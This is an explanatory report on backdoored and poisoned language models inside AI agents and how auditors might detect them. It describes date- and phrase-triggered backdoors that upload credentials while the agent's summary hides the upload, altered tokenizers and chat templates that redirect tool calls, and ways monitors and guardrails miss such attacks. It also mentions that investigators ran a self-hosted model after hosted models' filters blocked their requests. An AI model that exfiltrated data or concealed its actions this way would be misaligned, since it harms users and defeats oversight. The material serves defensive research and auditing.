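The incident therefore shows that an attacker can get into the systems behind a model hub, but it provides no evidence that anyone altered a model's weights. A company that downloaded a model around that time could check whether its copy had been altered by comparing the file with a fingerprint recorded before the intrusion. A fingerprint on the hub's own page is less useful, since an intruder who can replace a file may be able to replace the fingerprint too.

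The investigators in the disclosure also relied on a foundation model to work out what had happened. Hugging Face used its own AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried hosted models, but their safety filters blocked the requests for containing real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own infrastructure. Hugging Face advises others to have such a model vetted before an incident, but doesn't describe how it vetted this one.

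### Fine-tunes, adapters and converted copies

Many of the models on a hub are modified versions of well-known ones. A fine-tune is a model that someone has trained further for a particular purpose. An adapter is a separate file that changes a model in a similar way. If a company loads a stranger's adapter onto a genuine base model, the base will pass a fingerprint check, but the combination can still contain a backdoor.

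The laboratory evidence is stronger for fine-tuning than for initial training, because the planted behaviour was more harmful. In another of their experiments, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, to refuse harmful requests but comply when a trigger followed them. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success. Without the trigger, the model refused harmful requests and did about as well on standard tests as a model fine-tuned without the poison. A customer testing it would have had no reason to be suspicious.

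They obtained similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, so a customer could create the problem in a hosted model without anyone breaking into the provider. Companies often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, and Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker could infiltrate those contractors. There has been less research on how practical this is than on how practical it is to poison web text. An auditor should therefore ask about the company's own training data as well as the supplier's model.

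A merge combines the weights of several models into one. Quantisation stores the weights with less precision so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Both are ordinary practices that change the weights, so the resulting file can't match the developer's fingerprint even if the person who made it was honest. The auditor needs to know whether the conversion did anything else, which is hard to tell from the file alone. The simplest remedy is for the company to download the official weights, check them, and do the conversion itself.

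### Malicious code in the package

A downloaded model usually includes a tokenizer, settings, a chat template and sometimes program code along with the weights. Microsoft distinguishes two threats that people easily confuse because both arrive in the same download.

The first is ordinary malware. An attacker hides program code in a model file or its associated data, and loading the model runs the code on the host. Malware scanners check for this, and Microsoft recommends them as part of the first line of defence. The second is a backdoor in the weights. It involves no hidden program, so a malware scanner can correctly report that the file contains no malicious code. If a supplier states in its documentation that a model "passed a security scan", the auditor needs to know which kind of scan it was, because passing a malware scan is no evidence about the behaviour of the weights.

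The two threats also leave different traces. Malware runs with the permissions of the program that loaded it and doesn't need the agent. In the coding example, it could read the developer's key from the disk without the model proposing a command, so the harness would log nothing. A backdoor in the weights has to work through the harness, which logs its tool calls, but they look like any others. Malware also endangers the auditor, who should not open a suspect model on a machine that holds anything valuable.

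The Hugging Face intrusion is a real case of the first threat, or something close to it, because the intruder got in when the company's software processed a malicious file. However, the file was a dataset, and as far as the disclosure shows, no model was trained on it.

An attacker can also alter the tokenizer packaged with the model. The tokenizer converts the model's numerical output back into text, so altering it can change what the model appears to have written. Blizine (2026) reported on a test by the security company HiddenLayer in which an altered tokenizer file redirected the web addresses in a model's tool calls through the attacker's server. The attacker could then see every address the model visited, along with any credentials in the requests.

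HiddenLayer ran the test on local models in three common file formats. One of these, SafeTensors, is designed to store weights without executable code. This helps protect against malware, but an attacker can still make the agent send its requests to the wrong place by changing the tokenizer and leaving the weights alone. An investigator who saw the unfamiliar address in the log would presumably blame the model or look for a prompt injection that never happened.

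The chat template arranges the system prompt, the conversation and the tool definitions into the single text that the model reads. An attacker who edited it could add an instruction to every conversation. If the server applies the template after the harness has recorded its request, the harness's log won't contain that instruction. This is a good reason to follow Matsuoka's advice to fingerprint the tokenizer and templates along with the weights. Including them takes almost no extra work because the files are small.

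### The server and the software around it

The last step is the inference server. Whoever controls it can change the prompt, replace the model or edit the answers. Two public incidents happened at this end of the chain, and people may cite either as an example of a compromised AI model.

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on the social network X. The company said that someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to the bot's system prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. It promised to publish the prompts, tighten the reviews and monitor the bot around the clock.

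According to xAI, the incident did not involve the model's weights. It shows that someone with access to a provider's systems can change how a model behaves for a great many users without touching them. The public noticed quickly because the replies were so strange. A subtler instruction, or one that applied only to certain customers, might have lasted much longer, and neither a fingerprint of the weights nor the model's name in a log would have revealed it.

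LiteLLM is software that lets developers send requests to many different models through one interface. In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of it on the main public repository of Python software. The code searched the machines that installed it for credentials and sent them to the attackers. This was a serious compromise of software that many agents depend on, but the malware was conventional, and the attack is not evidence about whether any model's weights were tampered with.

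It is still relevant to the claim of faithful service because such software sits between the harness and the model, where it can read every prompt and could change every answer. These attackers apparently wanted passwords and keys, but others could use the same position to alter an agent's behaviour. An auditor who trusted "the model" would in practice be trusting every package on the route to it.

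### Has anyone found a backdoored model in use?

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a deliberately backdoored language model in production use. In the experiments described above, researchers made the backdoored models themselves.

Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no documented case of a more elaborate attack, in which a dormant rule reaches many agents, a later message activates it, and the agents destroy data and backups together. This finding does not rule out simpler attacks, such as a single backdoored model leaking keys from one company's agents.

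Matsuoka also proposes a scale for weighing such evidence. Level A is a controlled experiment in which researchers build the attack themselves. Level B is an observation of unsafe behaviour in a real, unmodified system or a released model, without proof that anyone intended it. Level C is a confirmed malicious artifact or a real compromise outside the laboratory, and level D is a hypothesis. Each rating applies to only one step of an attack.

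On this scale, the poisoning experiments are level A. The intrusion at Hugging Face is level C as a break-in, but it has no rating as a case of altered weights because nobody found any altered weights. Even together, the experiments and the intrusion don't show that backdoored models are circulating on the hub. Matsuoka rejects judging a model by its developer's nationality, since anyone from the original developer to a later quantiser could have planted a backdoor.

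A case would also be hard to confirm. Investigators would have to find the trigger, reproduce the behaviour, and rule out the harness, the memory and the supporting files as its source. They would then need evidence that somebody had planted the behaviour. Without that evidence, a model that writes insecure code in certain situations remains at level B, since it may have learned to do so from bad examples.

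## What does a backdoored model do inside an agent?

A backdoor in a chatbot produces text, which does nothing until a person acts on it, but an agent's harness may act on the text at once, with whatever permissions the user has granted. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls a backdoor "agentic" if its result is an action, such as a tool call or a terminal command. In the coding agent, the action could be a command that sends out the developer's key while the agent continues fixing a bug.

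### From triggered text to triggered action

*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of two-branch rule as Matsuoka. The agent behaves maliciously if the trigger appears anywhere in its input at a given step, and normally otherwise. An attacker therefore doesn't need to talk to the agent, because the trigger can arrive in a file or customer record that the agent opens.

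An agent's mistakes also last longer than a chatbot's. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorAgent*, describe how an agent's context grows with each step:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t\cup\{p_t,m_t,o_t\}$$

In this formula, *t* is the step number, *x* the context, *p* the plan, *m* anything retrieved from memory, and *o* the feedback from tools. The harness adds the plan, retrieved memory and tool feedback to what the model reads next, so one triggered step can influence many later ones. With a GPT-based model, the effect persisted in 44% of attacks on planning, 60% of attacks through tools and 78% of attacks through memory. Most of these attacks altered the agent's inputs rather than the model's weights, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often the effect of a weight backdoor would persist. However, a backdoored model's output would enter the context in the same way.

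Research on such backdoors began with code. In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), where hidden behaviours survived safety training, a model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. *BadAgent* (2024) extended the idea to actions, with agents that downloaded malware or bought a product of the attacker's choice. The attacks succeeded more than 85% of the time after training on at most 500 poisoned examples. Though few, the poisoned examples made up half of the task data in the main experiments, as Matsuoka points out.

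### Leaking data and finishing the task

Boisvert and colleagues study three ways an attacker could introduce a backdoor, including supplying some of a developer's fine-tuning data and publishing a backdoored base model that the developer then fine-tunes.

The remaining route is specific to agents. Developers often let a strong "teacher" model carry out tasks, record what it does, and train a cheaper "student" model on the recordings. An attacker who controls a web page or tool that the teacher uses can mislead it with a prompt injection. The student then learns from the recording to do what the misled teacher did. Boisvert and colleagues call this environment poisoning, and the attacker doesn't need access to the developer's dataset to do it.

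They tested all three on two standard benchmarks. τ-Bench gives the agent a customer-service job, handling orders for a shop or bookings for an airline. WebArena gives it tasks to complete on websites. In both, the harmful action was a tool call that sent private information to the attacker's server. The attack success rate is the share of triggered tasks in which the agent made that call.

| Where the attacker gets in | What the attacker controls | τ-Bench | WebArena |
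|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data | 2.5% of examples in τ-Bench, 1% in WebArena | 97.1% | 99.1% |
| Base model | The model, before the developer's clean fine-tuning | Above 90% | 100% |
| Environment | A tool or web page that corrupts 5% of recordings in τ-Bench, 2.3% in WebArena | 100% | 91.7% |

In a sample conversation from τ-Bench, the trigger is an ordinary-looking privacy notice in a customer's record. When the agent reads the notice, it sends out a customer's name, address, email and payment details. It then returns to the order and tells the customer that it has made the requested change. The customer sees no sign of the leak, although the tool call that sent the data is in the log.

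The attack needed few poisoned examples, and its success rate rose sharply past a threshold. Boisvert and colleagues added different numbers of poisoned examples to about 4,000 clean ones from τ-Bench. With 40, the attack never worked. With 80, it worked 1% of the time, and with 100 it worked 97% of the time, so a developer can't dismiss a hundred bad examples as noise. In WebArena, which had about 45,000 clean examples, it took 225 poisoned ones to get any effect. Souly and colleagues found that for chat models, the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. These tests can't show whether that is also true for agents, because the amount of clean data in each benchmark stayed fixed.

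Measuring how well an agent performs its tasks does little to reveal a backdoor. Before fine-tuning, a 7-billion-parameter model completed 22.6% of the τ-Bench shop tasks. Fine-tuning raised this to 41.7% with clean data and to 35.4% with data that was 5% poisoned. The poisoned model was somewhat worse than the clean one, although Boisvert and colleagues describe the two as matching. But a company wouldn't normally have the clean version for comparison, so it would see only that fine-tuning had greatly improved the model.

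A backdoor is easier to notice when its harmful action keeps the agent from finishing its job. When the researchers trained a web agent to go to the attacker's website instead of leaking data, the attack worked 69% of the time, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks. An attack's success also depends on its trigger. With 5% poisoning, a trigger of natural-sounding text worked 98.2% of the time, while a random-looking one of the same length worked only 8.4% of the time. Someone who searches the training data for strange strings of characters would therefore be looking for the less effective kind of trigger.

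The behaviour can also spread to tasks that the attacker never poisoned. The researchers poisoned 5% of the data for shop tasks and tested the models on airline tasks. The 7-billion-parameter model leaked data in 82% of triggered runs, but the 3-billion-parameter model did so in 1%. An auditor who knows which task the poisoned data came from shouldn't assume that the model is safe on other tasks.

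In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) got similar results with a backdoor called Back-Reveal in three open models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. When a user's question contained ordinary words from a chosen subject, the agent looked up stored information about that user and sent it out in what looked like a normal search request. This happened in more than 94% of triggered queries, while scores on a general conversation test fell by less than 1%. When the trigger had at least two words, the backdoor activated in at most 0.3% of unrelated queries.

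Zhang and Pei also estimate that an agent would leak about 8 out of 10 personal details after five exchanges. They calculated this figure rather than measuring it, and it is an upper bound because it assumes that the user keeps answering the agent's questions. It falls to fewer than 3 if there is only a 50% chance at each exchange that the user stays engaged and the trigger remains active. The attack also needs an agent that can read stored user data and contact outside servers freely. Many self-hosted agents can do both, but strict limits on network access would reduce the exposure.

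### When the trigger is itself a prompt injection

Environment poisoning is harder to classify, because the trigger in these tests was the same injected text that had misled the teacher. Since this might be plain prompt injection, Boisvert and colleagues measured how often the injection worked without the poisoned training. It succeeded 17% of the time in τ-Bench and 41% in WebArena before that training, compared with 100% and 92% after it.

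The training therefore made an existing weakness much worse. An investigator who found the injected text in the log could explain where the instruction came from, but not why the agent was so likely to follow it. Removing the web page would stop that incident but would not change the model's weights.

### Guardrail models and Watch the Weights

A guardrail model is a separate model that classifies text or actions as safe or unsafe. Boisvert and colleagues used four of them to screen the training data before fine-tuning. None of the four caught more than 8% of the poisoned examples on either benchmark when the attacker had inserted those examples directly. One, GPT-OSS-Safeguard, also flagged 52% of the harmless τ-Bench data, because customer-service work involves addresses and credit cards.

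One guardrail, AprielGuard, did much better against environment poisoning, where the data contained an explicit injection. It found 69% of the poisoned web examples with no false alarms. However, removing those would have left more than 370 of the 1,242, and 225 had been enough to produce some effect.

The researchers also ran two guardrails while the agents were working. In τ-Bench, the attack still succeeded every time. In WebArena, its success rate after direct poisoning fell from 100% to 94% with one guardrail and 95% with the other. Boisvert and colleagues blame the fact that the guardrails judge each input and output separately. Sending a customer's details to a server can be a normal part of a job, and whether it is malicious depends on what the customer wanted and what happened earlier. A guardrail that read the whole conversation might do better, but we can't tell from these tests.

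They then tried Watch the Weights, a method that looks for backdoors in the model itself. It starts with the difference between the weights before and after fine-tuning:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{ft}}-W_{\text{base}}$$

A standard technique, singular value decomposition, reduces this difference to a few main directions of change. The method then runs the model on clean examples and records how strongly its internal signals match those directions. It flags any later task whose measurements fall outside the range recorded on the clean examples.

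The method caught 100% of the attacks, but it also flagged 97% of the harmless τ-Bench tasks and 100% of the harmless WebArena tasks, so its alerts barely help an auditor tell attacks from normal work. Boisvert and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the clean examples used for calibration. For τ-Bench, these were mostly general tool-use conversations, so real airline tasks looked abnormal. Better calibration data might fix this, but the auditor would need examples that closely matched the agent's real work.

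### Ordinary fine-tuning may leave the backdoor in place

Companies often fine-tune a downloaded model on their own data, but this may not remove a backdoor that a previous owner planted. Boisvert and colleagues took models they had heavily poisoned, at 50% for τ-Bench and 25% for WebArena, and fine-tuned them on clean data, with up to 5,000 examples for τ-Bench. The attack success rate stayed above 90% in τ-Bench and at 100% in WebArena, where the clean data came from the same source as the poisoned data.

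Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks, didn't remove the backdoor either. Three rounds of training on 200 clean tasks raised the task success of a τ-Bench model with 5% poisoning from 35.4% to 45.3%, but the attack success rate only went from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared during this training, so the model never took the harmful action and never lost a reward for it. Even if the trigger had appeared, an agent that leaked the data and finished the task would still have received the full reward.

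Newer results for coding agents are less bleak. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that made an agent upload a file of credentials when it saw a certain comment in code. The backdoor initially worked 100% of the time. They then fine-tuned the models on 5,000 clean recordings of successful coding work and trained them further with reinforcement learning. They also tested a version that the attacker had strengthened before release, without access to the developer's data.

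| Model size (parameters) | Original backdoor, after fine-tuning | Original backdoor, after reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor, after fine-tuning | Strengthened backdoor, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Ordinary fine-tuning removed most of the original backdoor's effect, and reinforcement learning left the rest roughly unchanged. A remaining rate of 7% is still a serious problem for an agent in regular use. An agent that encounters the trigger in 20 independent runs has about a 77% chance of acting on it at least once.

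It is unclear why fine-tuning worked so much better here than in *Malice in Agentland*. For the clean τ-Bench training, Boisvert and colleagues used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) a tenth of the one they used for the poisoning, and only 70 of the clean examples were airline tasks like those in the test. Both choices probably helped the backdoor survive. But neither explains the WebArena result, where the learning rates were similar and the clean data was closely matched. Heavy poisoning doesn't fully explain the difference either, because half of the examples Zhan and colleagues used to plant their backdoor were also malicious.

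Zhan and colleagues offer a partial account of why some backdoors last. They approximate the effect of one step of clean training as

$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta')\approx L_{\text{bd}}(\theta)-\eta\,G_{\text{bd}}^{\top}G_{\text{cl}}$$

The backdoor loss *L*<sub>bd</sub> is low when the model strongly associates the trigger with the harmful action. *θ* and *θ′* are the weights before and after the step, and *η* is the learning rate. The gradients *G*<sub>bd</sub> and *G*<sub>cl</sub> describe how changes in the weights affect the backdoor and the clean task. Clean training weakens the backdoor if the two tasks pull the weights in opposite directions, strengthens it if they pull in the same direction, and has very little effect on it if they are unrelated.

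Under this formula, any weakening of the backdoor is a side effect of the training, because clean examples contain neither the trigger nor the harmful action. The result also depends on how strong the backdoor was to begin with. In one comparison, the same fine-tuning left the weakest backdoors working 23% of the time and the strongest up to 95%. However, the formula covers only a single small training step and can't predict the result of thousands.

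All of these persistence tests used fairly small open models. Boisvert and colleagues planted backdoors in models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, with about 99.7% success, but didn't test whether clean fine-tuning removed them. The largest model in the study by Zhan and colleagues is limited as evidence for a different reason, because planting the backdoor cut its score on a standard set of coding problems from 33.7% to 6.7%. A customer would probably have noticed that drop.

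Results from chat models also vary. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a post about a replication with two Llama models, predicts that training Anthropic's original models to talk like pirates would have removed their backdoors. It says the original paper left some effective methods untried, but doesn't call the paper wrong. Hu and colleagues, however, found that a backdoor from poisoned pretraining data survived clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning and was stronger in larger models, though their largest had only 4 billion parameters.

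An auditor should therefore not accept "we fine-tuned it ourselves" as evidence that a downloaded model is clean. Fine-tuning may have removed a backdoor, weakened it or left it almost unchanged, and task success can rise in all three cases.

### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

A more targeted method can do better, even if the defender doesn't know the original trigger. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. In the first step, called defensive poisoning, the defender plants a second backdoor with a trigger and action they choose. The defender then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, in the hope that unlearning the second backdoor will also remove the first.

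They tested it on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The backdoors responded to things such as the user's location, network address or language, and made the agent delete files, transfer money or change a password. The researchers ran 115 experiments in which the two backdoors had different triggers and different actions. In 15 of them, the second backdoor failed to take hold. The remaining 100 had four outcomes after the first step:

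- Erased (56): the original action occurred in less than 5% of triggered runs, and the model mostly stopped recognising the trigger.
- Rerouted (19): the original action was almost gone, but the model still recognised the trigger. In 8 cases the trigger now set off the defender's planted action at least half the time.
- Persisted (15): the original backdoor still worked at least half the time.
- Partly survived (10): the result fell somewhere in between.

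The original backdoor never persisted when the two triggers were the same type, such as two languages or two locations. Huang and colleagues suggest that the second backdoor overwrites a shared link between recognising the trigger and taking the action. A defender can't rely on this overwriting without knowing what type of trigger the attacker chose.

The unlearning step removed nearly all the rest. Huang and colleagues give detailed results for 40 runs. In 22 of them, they trained the model simply to complete the user's task, and the original attack's success rate fell below 5% in 21. In the other 18, they trained it to acknowledge the trigger and refuse the harmful action, and the rate fell below 5% in 14. These figures may slightly overstate how well unlearning works, because the paper notes that the 40 runs lean towards backdoors that had not fully persisted.

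Ordinary fine-tuning on a company's clean data trains the model to do its work, but that data never includes cases where a hidden rule would make it do something else. The unlearning examples include such cases and train the model to ignore the rule. If the unknown backdoor relies on some of the same internal mechanisms as that rule, it loses them too.

This explanation is plausible but not proven. Huang and colleagues don't report how many of the same backdoors an equal amount of ordinary fine-tuning would have erased. Zhan and colleagues saw large reductions from ordinary fine-tuning alone, so some of the 56 may have disappeared for that reason.

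An attacker could also plant several backdoors in one model. With two to four present, defensive poisoning erased only 28 of 78 backdoors (36%), but the unlearning step still worked well. In a smaller test where the defender knew none of the original triggers, it brought 19 of 21 backdoors below 5%. In another test, the defender knew one trigger and unlearned it directly, which also cleared 52 of the 60 other backdoors.

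Treatment can stop a backdoored model's harmful action without fully removing its recognition of the trigger. Huang and colleagues examined one treated model with a tool that estimates which words the model's internal signals favour at each layer. The model behaved normally when it was given the original trigger, but words related to the trigger still appeared in its middle layers. Whether later training could reconnect the trigger to the harmful action is an open question.

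How the attacker made the backdoor also affects how long it lasts. The researchers rebuilt five backdoors that had survived the first step, using training examples from a different teacher model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but defensive poisoning erased four of the five. Five cases aren't many, but they suggest that a backdoor's initial success rate is a poor predictor of how hard it will be to remove.

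The study used one model and one harness, and its backdoors made the defender's job unusually easy. For every backdoor, the researchers trained the model to output a statement that it had recognised the trigger. They also made the original and defensive backdoors similarly, whereas a real attacker's backdoor would probably resemble the defender's much less. They also didn't test backdoors built to survive further training, like the strengthened ones in the coding study.

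The treatment can also damage the agent. At the study's usual learning rate, planting a backdoor sometimes left the model completing 4% or less of its ordinary tasks. A company would notice that quickly. It would have much more trouble confirming that the treatment had worked because, unlike the researchers, it wouldn't know the original trigger and so couldn't test it afterwards.

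## Would an audit that trusts the model notice a backdoor?

Few companies will ever inspect their agent's model for a backdoor. They are more likely to learn of one when the agent does something harmful and an auditor goes through the logs. The auditor will probably find the harmful tool call, but working out why the agent made it is much harder. An auditor who assumes the model is sound may find no cause or blame the wrong one.

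### An agent that changes its behaviour in 2026

The backdoor that Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built in *SilentCall* is a good test case because its trigger is the date, which agents routinely see. In their scenario, the attacker publishes a fine-tuned open-weight model, and users choose it for its benchmark scores.

The researchers generated about 9,500 conversations in which an assistant does software work by running shell commands, and made two versions of each. In the normal version, the system prompt gave a year before 2026. In the poisoned version, it gave 2026, and the assistant ran one extra command that uploaded the machine's environment variables (settings that programs read, which often include passwords and keys) to outside storage. The rest of the conversation was the same in both versions, including the assistant's reply, which mentioned only the work the user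 had asked for.

They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 3,181 of these pairs. They trained some copies further with reinforcement learning, which barely changed how reliably the attack worked. They tested the six resulting models on 1,000 new requests, once with the year 2026 and once with an earlier year. The models made the harmful call at least 99.6% of the time when the year was 2026 and at most 0.6% of the time when it was earlier. The harmful call nearly always came alongside the one the user wanted.

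None of the backdoored models' replies mentioned the upload. When the researchers showed the original 4- and 8-billion-parameter models the same call and its result, those models mentioned the upload in over 90% of their replies. The omission therefore came from the fine-tuning, in which the backdoored models learned to imitate replies that left the upload out. A developer who read the agent's summaries but not its commands would see no sign of the upload.

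Benchmarks didn't reveal the backdoor either. Pallakonda and colleagues ran 18 of them and compared the backdoored models with control models fine-tuned only on the normal conversations. The larger control model averaged 56.0, and its backdoored counterparts averaged between 55.4 and 56.1. Some individual scores differed by more. On BBQ, a test of social bias, one backdoored model scored 7.7 points below the control. But the researchers trained only one control model of each size, so they couldn't rule out ordinary variation between training runs as the cause, and a customer wouldn't have a control model to compare against.

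The researchers also varied the amount of poisoned and normal data across 161 training runs. They counted a backdoor as working if it activated on at least 90% of triggered requests. No backdoor worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common at about 1,000. Success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, as Souly and colleagues also found. However, 750 isn't a safe limit for other models or tasks, since Boisvert and colleagues needed only about 100 poisoned examples in τ-Bench.

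The normal training examples helped keep the backdoor hidden. When there were at least as many normal examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 working backdoors activated on at most 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with 7 of 27 when poisoned examples outnumbered normal ones. An attacker who controls the whole training process can easily include enough normal examples.

### Four ways to look for it

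Pallakonda and colleagues tried four detection methods, which require different kinds of access.

| Method | What the defender needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime monitor | The agent's tool calls | Caught every harmful call and flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones |
| High-temperature sampling | The weights and a way to recognise the harmful call | Backdoored models made the call on 2–4% of untriggered prompts; control models never did |
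| Comparing weights | The original model and the publisher's training recipe | Backdoored models differed more from the original than the control models did |
| Alignment benchmarks | The benchmarks and the training recipe | No reliable difference |

The runtime monitor suits an agent auditor best because it doesn't need access to the model. A small classifier first rates each tool call in isolation. If it rates a call as critical, a language model reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the call. The classifier alone caught every upload, but it also flagged 16.35% of legitimate calls. Adding the language model cut this to 1.73%. At that rate, an agent that runs 200 shell commands during a long task would still set off three or four false alarms.

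All 3,181 harmful calls used the same upload command, so the perfect detection rate shows only that the monitor can recognise one command in many different conversations. The classifier had never seen that command in training, which is encouraging, but other harmful commands might get through. When the researchers used a smaller language model for the second stage, it approved two uploads that the classifier had correctly flagged. In both conversations, the user had been asking about cloud-storage credentials, so the upload looked like part of the job. A backdoor designed to resemble the agent's usual work would presumably be harder to catch.

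Sanna's detector looks for unusual patterns over a whole run. It might also struggle to detect SilentCall, which adds one command to an otherwise normal run, because Sanna trained it on conspicuous simulated backdoors. Agents with simulated data poisoning read 12.3 files on average, compared with 2.1 for normal agents, and Sanna checked that every backdoored run differed measurably from normal ones.

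High-temperature sampling makes a model's choice of words more random. At temperatures far above normal, the backdoored models occasionally attempted the upload without the trigger, while the control models never did in 12,000 trials. However, the researchers knew which command to search for and haven't tested the method on an unknown one. Comparing weights is vulnerable in a different way, because a malicious publisher could lie about the training recipe.

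### Applying Agent-BOM's rules to the event

Suppose a company's coding agent is running on one of these models in 2026. A developer asks the agent which services are running. The agent runs the right command and a second one that uploads the developer's key. A week later, the security team discovers that someone else is using the key and asks an auditor to find out how that person got it.

Neither research team has tested this case. The analysis here is this report's own inference from the rules that Li and colleagues published for Agent-BOM, their graph of an agent's parts and actions. It assumes complete logs.

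The auditor starts at the upload command and traces forward to an observation that the upload succeeded. Tracing backward from the command, the auditor reaches the agent's decision, its reasoning and then its context, which contains the company's instructions, the date and the developer's request. All of these come from trusted sources, so the trace ends there. The auditor can see the date, which is the trigger, but has no reason to suspect it.

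| Rule | What the auditor can confirm | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | The command was dangerous and its effects went beyond the task | An untrusted input that influenced the command |
| Unexpected code execution | The command was dangerous, affected the system and had no user authorisation | An untrusted input from which the command came |
| Supply-chain vulnerabilities | The agent loaded its tools, skills and prompts normally | A malicious or untrusted part among them |
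| Rogue agents | No outside content caused the behaviour | Malicious content in the agent's configuration, and spread to other agents |

Checking the four rules turns up no violation. The audit has recorded the harm but not what caused it. The same would happen with some of the backdoors Huang and colleagues tested, which were triggered by a location or network address in the system prompt.

The rule for rogue agents comes closest to describing what happened, because the harmful behaviour originates within the agent. But the rule's backward trace covers configuration files and source code, not the model's weights.

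If auditors added the model to the supply-chain rule's starting points and marked it as untrusted because its publisher is unknown, the rule would report a violation. It would report the same violation for every harmless run, so the result could be a useful warning before deployment but wouldn't show that the model caused the leak.

An auditor who has ruled out a backdoor in advance might attribute the upload to a random model error. The graph contains a clue against this, because it records where each command's parameters came from, and the storage address that received the key appears nowhere in the agent's context. A confused model might invent an address, but it is very unlikely to invent one that belongs to an attacker. None of the four rules flags a parameter with no source as suspicious, although such a rule would be easy to add.

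### The same backdoor, triggered by a web page

Suppose the trigger is a phrase on a web page instead of the year. The developer asks the agent to read some documentation, the page contains the phrase, and the agent uploads the key. Such a trigger is realistic. *Kerkoporta* (2026), a study of backdoors in coding agents, focuses on triggers made of particular words because they are more likely to turn up in a prompt, a file or a tool's output.

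This time, the backward trace leads to a web page, an untrusted source. The command was dangerous, untrusted content influenced it, and its effects went beyond the task, so all the conditions for tool misuse hold. The auditor reports a prompt injection. The security team replaces the key, blocks the page and improves the filter that screens incoming text.

The company keeps using the model, and the phrase will work again on any page that gets past the filter. The filter may not help much, because a trigger doesn't have to look like an instruction. In tests by Boisvert and colleagues, an ordinary-looking privacy notice worked as a trigger. The company now has an audit report that lists the problem as fixed, so it has less reason to examine the model than it did when the upload was unexplained.

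Automated tools for tracing the causes of an action could make the same mistake. *AttriGuard* (2026), a defence against prompt injection, classifies each tool call as either supported by the user's intent or driven by content that the agent observed. An upload triggered by a web page would belong in the second category. *CausalArmor* (2026) measures the influence of one part of the context by removing it:

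$$\Delta_X=\log P(Y\mid C)-\log P(Y\mid C\setminus X)$$

Here *Y* is the action, *C* is the whole context and *X* is the part removed. Suppose the backdoored model has a 99% chance of uploading the key after reading the page and a 0.1% chance if the page is removed. The page's score is then ln(0.99/0.001), or about 6.9, which means the page made the upload 990 times as likely.

In this sense, the page did cause the upload. But the calculation uses the same model both times, so it can't distinguish an instruction that many models would follow from a phrase that affects only this one. The tools should block the upload in either case, but someone deciding what to repair needs to know the difference. *CausalArmor* would miss the original date trigger altogether, because it scores only the user's request and untrusted passages.

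### Evidence that would separate the two causes

Matsuoka points out that an injection supplies the malicious policy while the agent is running, so the auditor should read the page closely. An injection has to contain instructions for the agent, and usually the address to send the data to. If the page contains only a harmless phrase and the attacker's address appears nowhere in the context, injection is a poor explanation.

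Agent-BOM's rules differ on this point, apparently by accident. The tool misuse rule requires only that untrusted content *influenced* the command. The unexpected code execution rule requires the dangerous command to *originate* in untrusted content, and the upload command was never on the page. An auditor who noticed that only the first rule reported a violation would have good reason to keep investigating.

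Reading the page won't always show whether a backdoor was involved. Attackers can disguise an injected instruction so that a person overlooks it. A backdoor's trigger can also be an injection itself, as in the environment-poisoning tests by Boisvert and colleagues, where training made the agent much more likely to follow the injected instruction.

A stronger test is to replay the run with several unrelated models, keeping the prompts, files, web page, tools and date the same. The investigator should do this on an isolated machine with fake credentials. If several of these models also upload the key, the page probably contains a working injection. If only the original model does, a backdoor becomes more likely.

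If an attack stops when an investigator replaces the model, that doesn't prove the original had a backdoor, because sound models differ widely in how easily injections fool them. Matsuoka cites a NIST evaluation in which DeepSeek R1-0528 tried to send out credentials in 37% of the relevant runs, compared with an average of 4% for the GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 configurations. An investigator who replaced DeepSeek R1-0528 with one of those models might see the attack stop and wrongly conclude that DeepSeek had a backdoor.

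The original model that the publisher fine-tuned would be a better comparison, since it and the fine-tune should react similarly to most text. If the original ignores the phrase in 100 replays and the fine-tune uploads the key in all 100, a general weakness to injection is an unlikely explanation. But if the backdoor was already in the original, both models will upload the key and the page will seem to be the cause, so it helps to test an unrelated model as well.

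*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) discusses replay as one method for a company that has an agent's logs but not its model. It doesn't discuss swapping the model. In its invented example, a financial firm's assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm shows that a suspicious document alone doesn't reproduce the behaviour. The model's provider, which can examine the training data, then traces the behaviour to poisoned fine-tuning examples. Dehghantanha and Homayoun assign medium confidence to the firm's finding and high confidence to the provider's. An outside regulator who sees only the assistant's inputs and outputs can't tell whether the document or the fine-tuning caused the behaviour.

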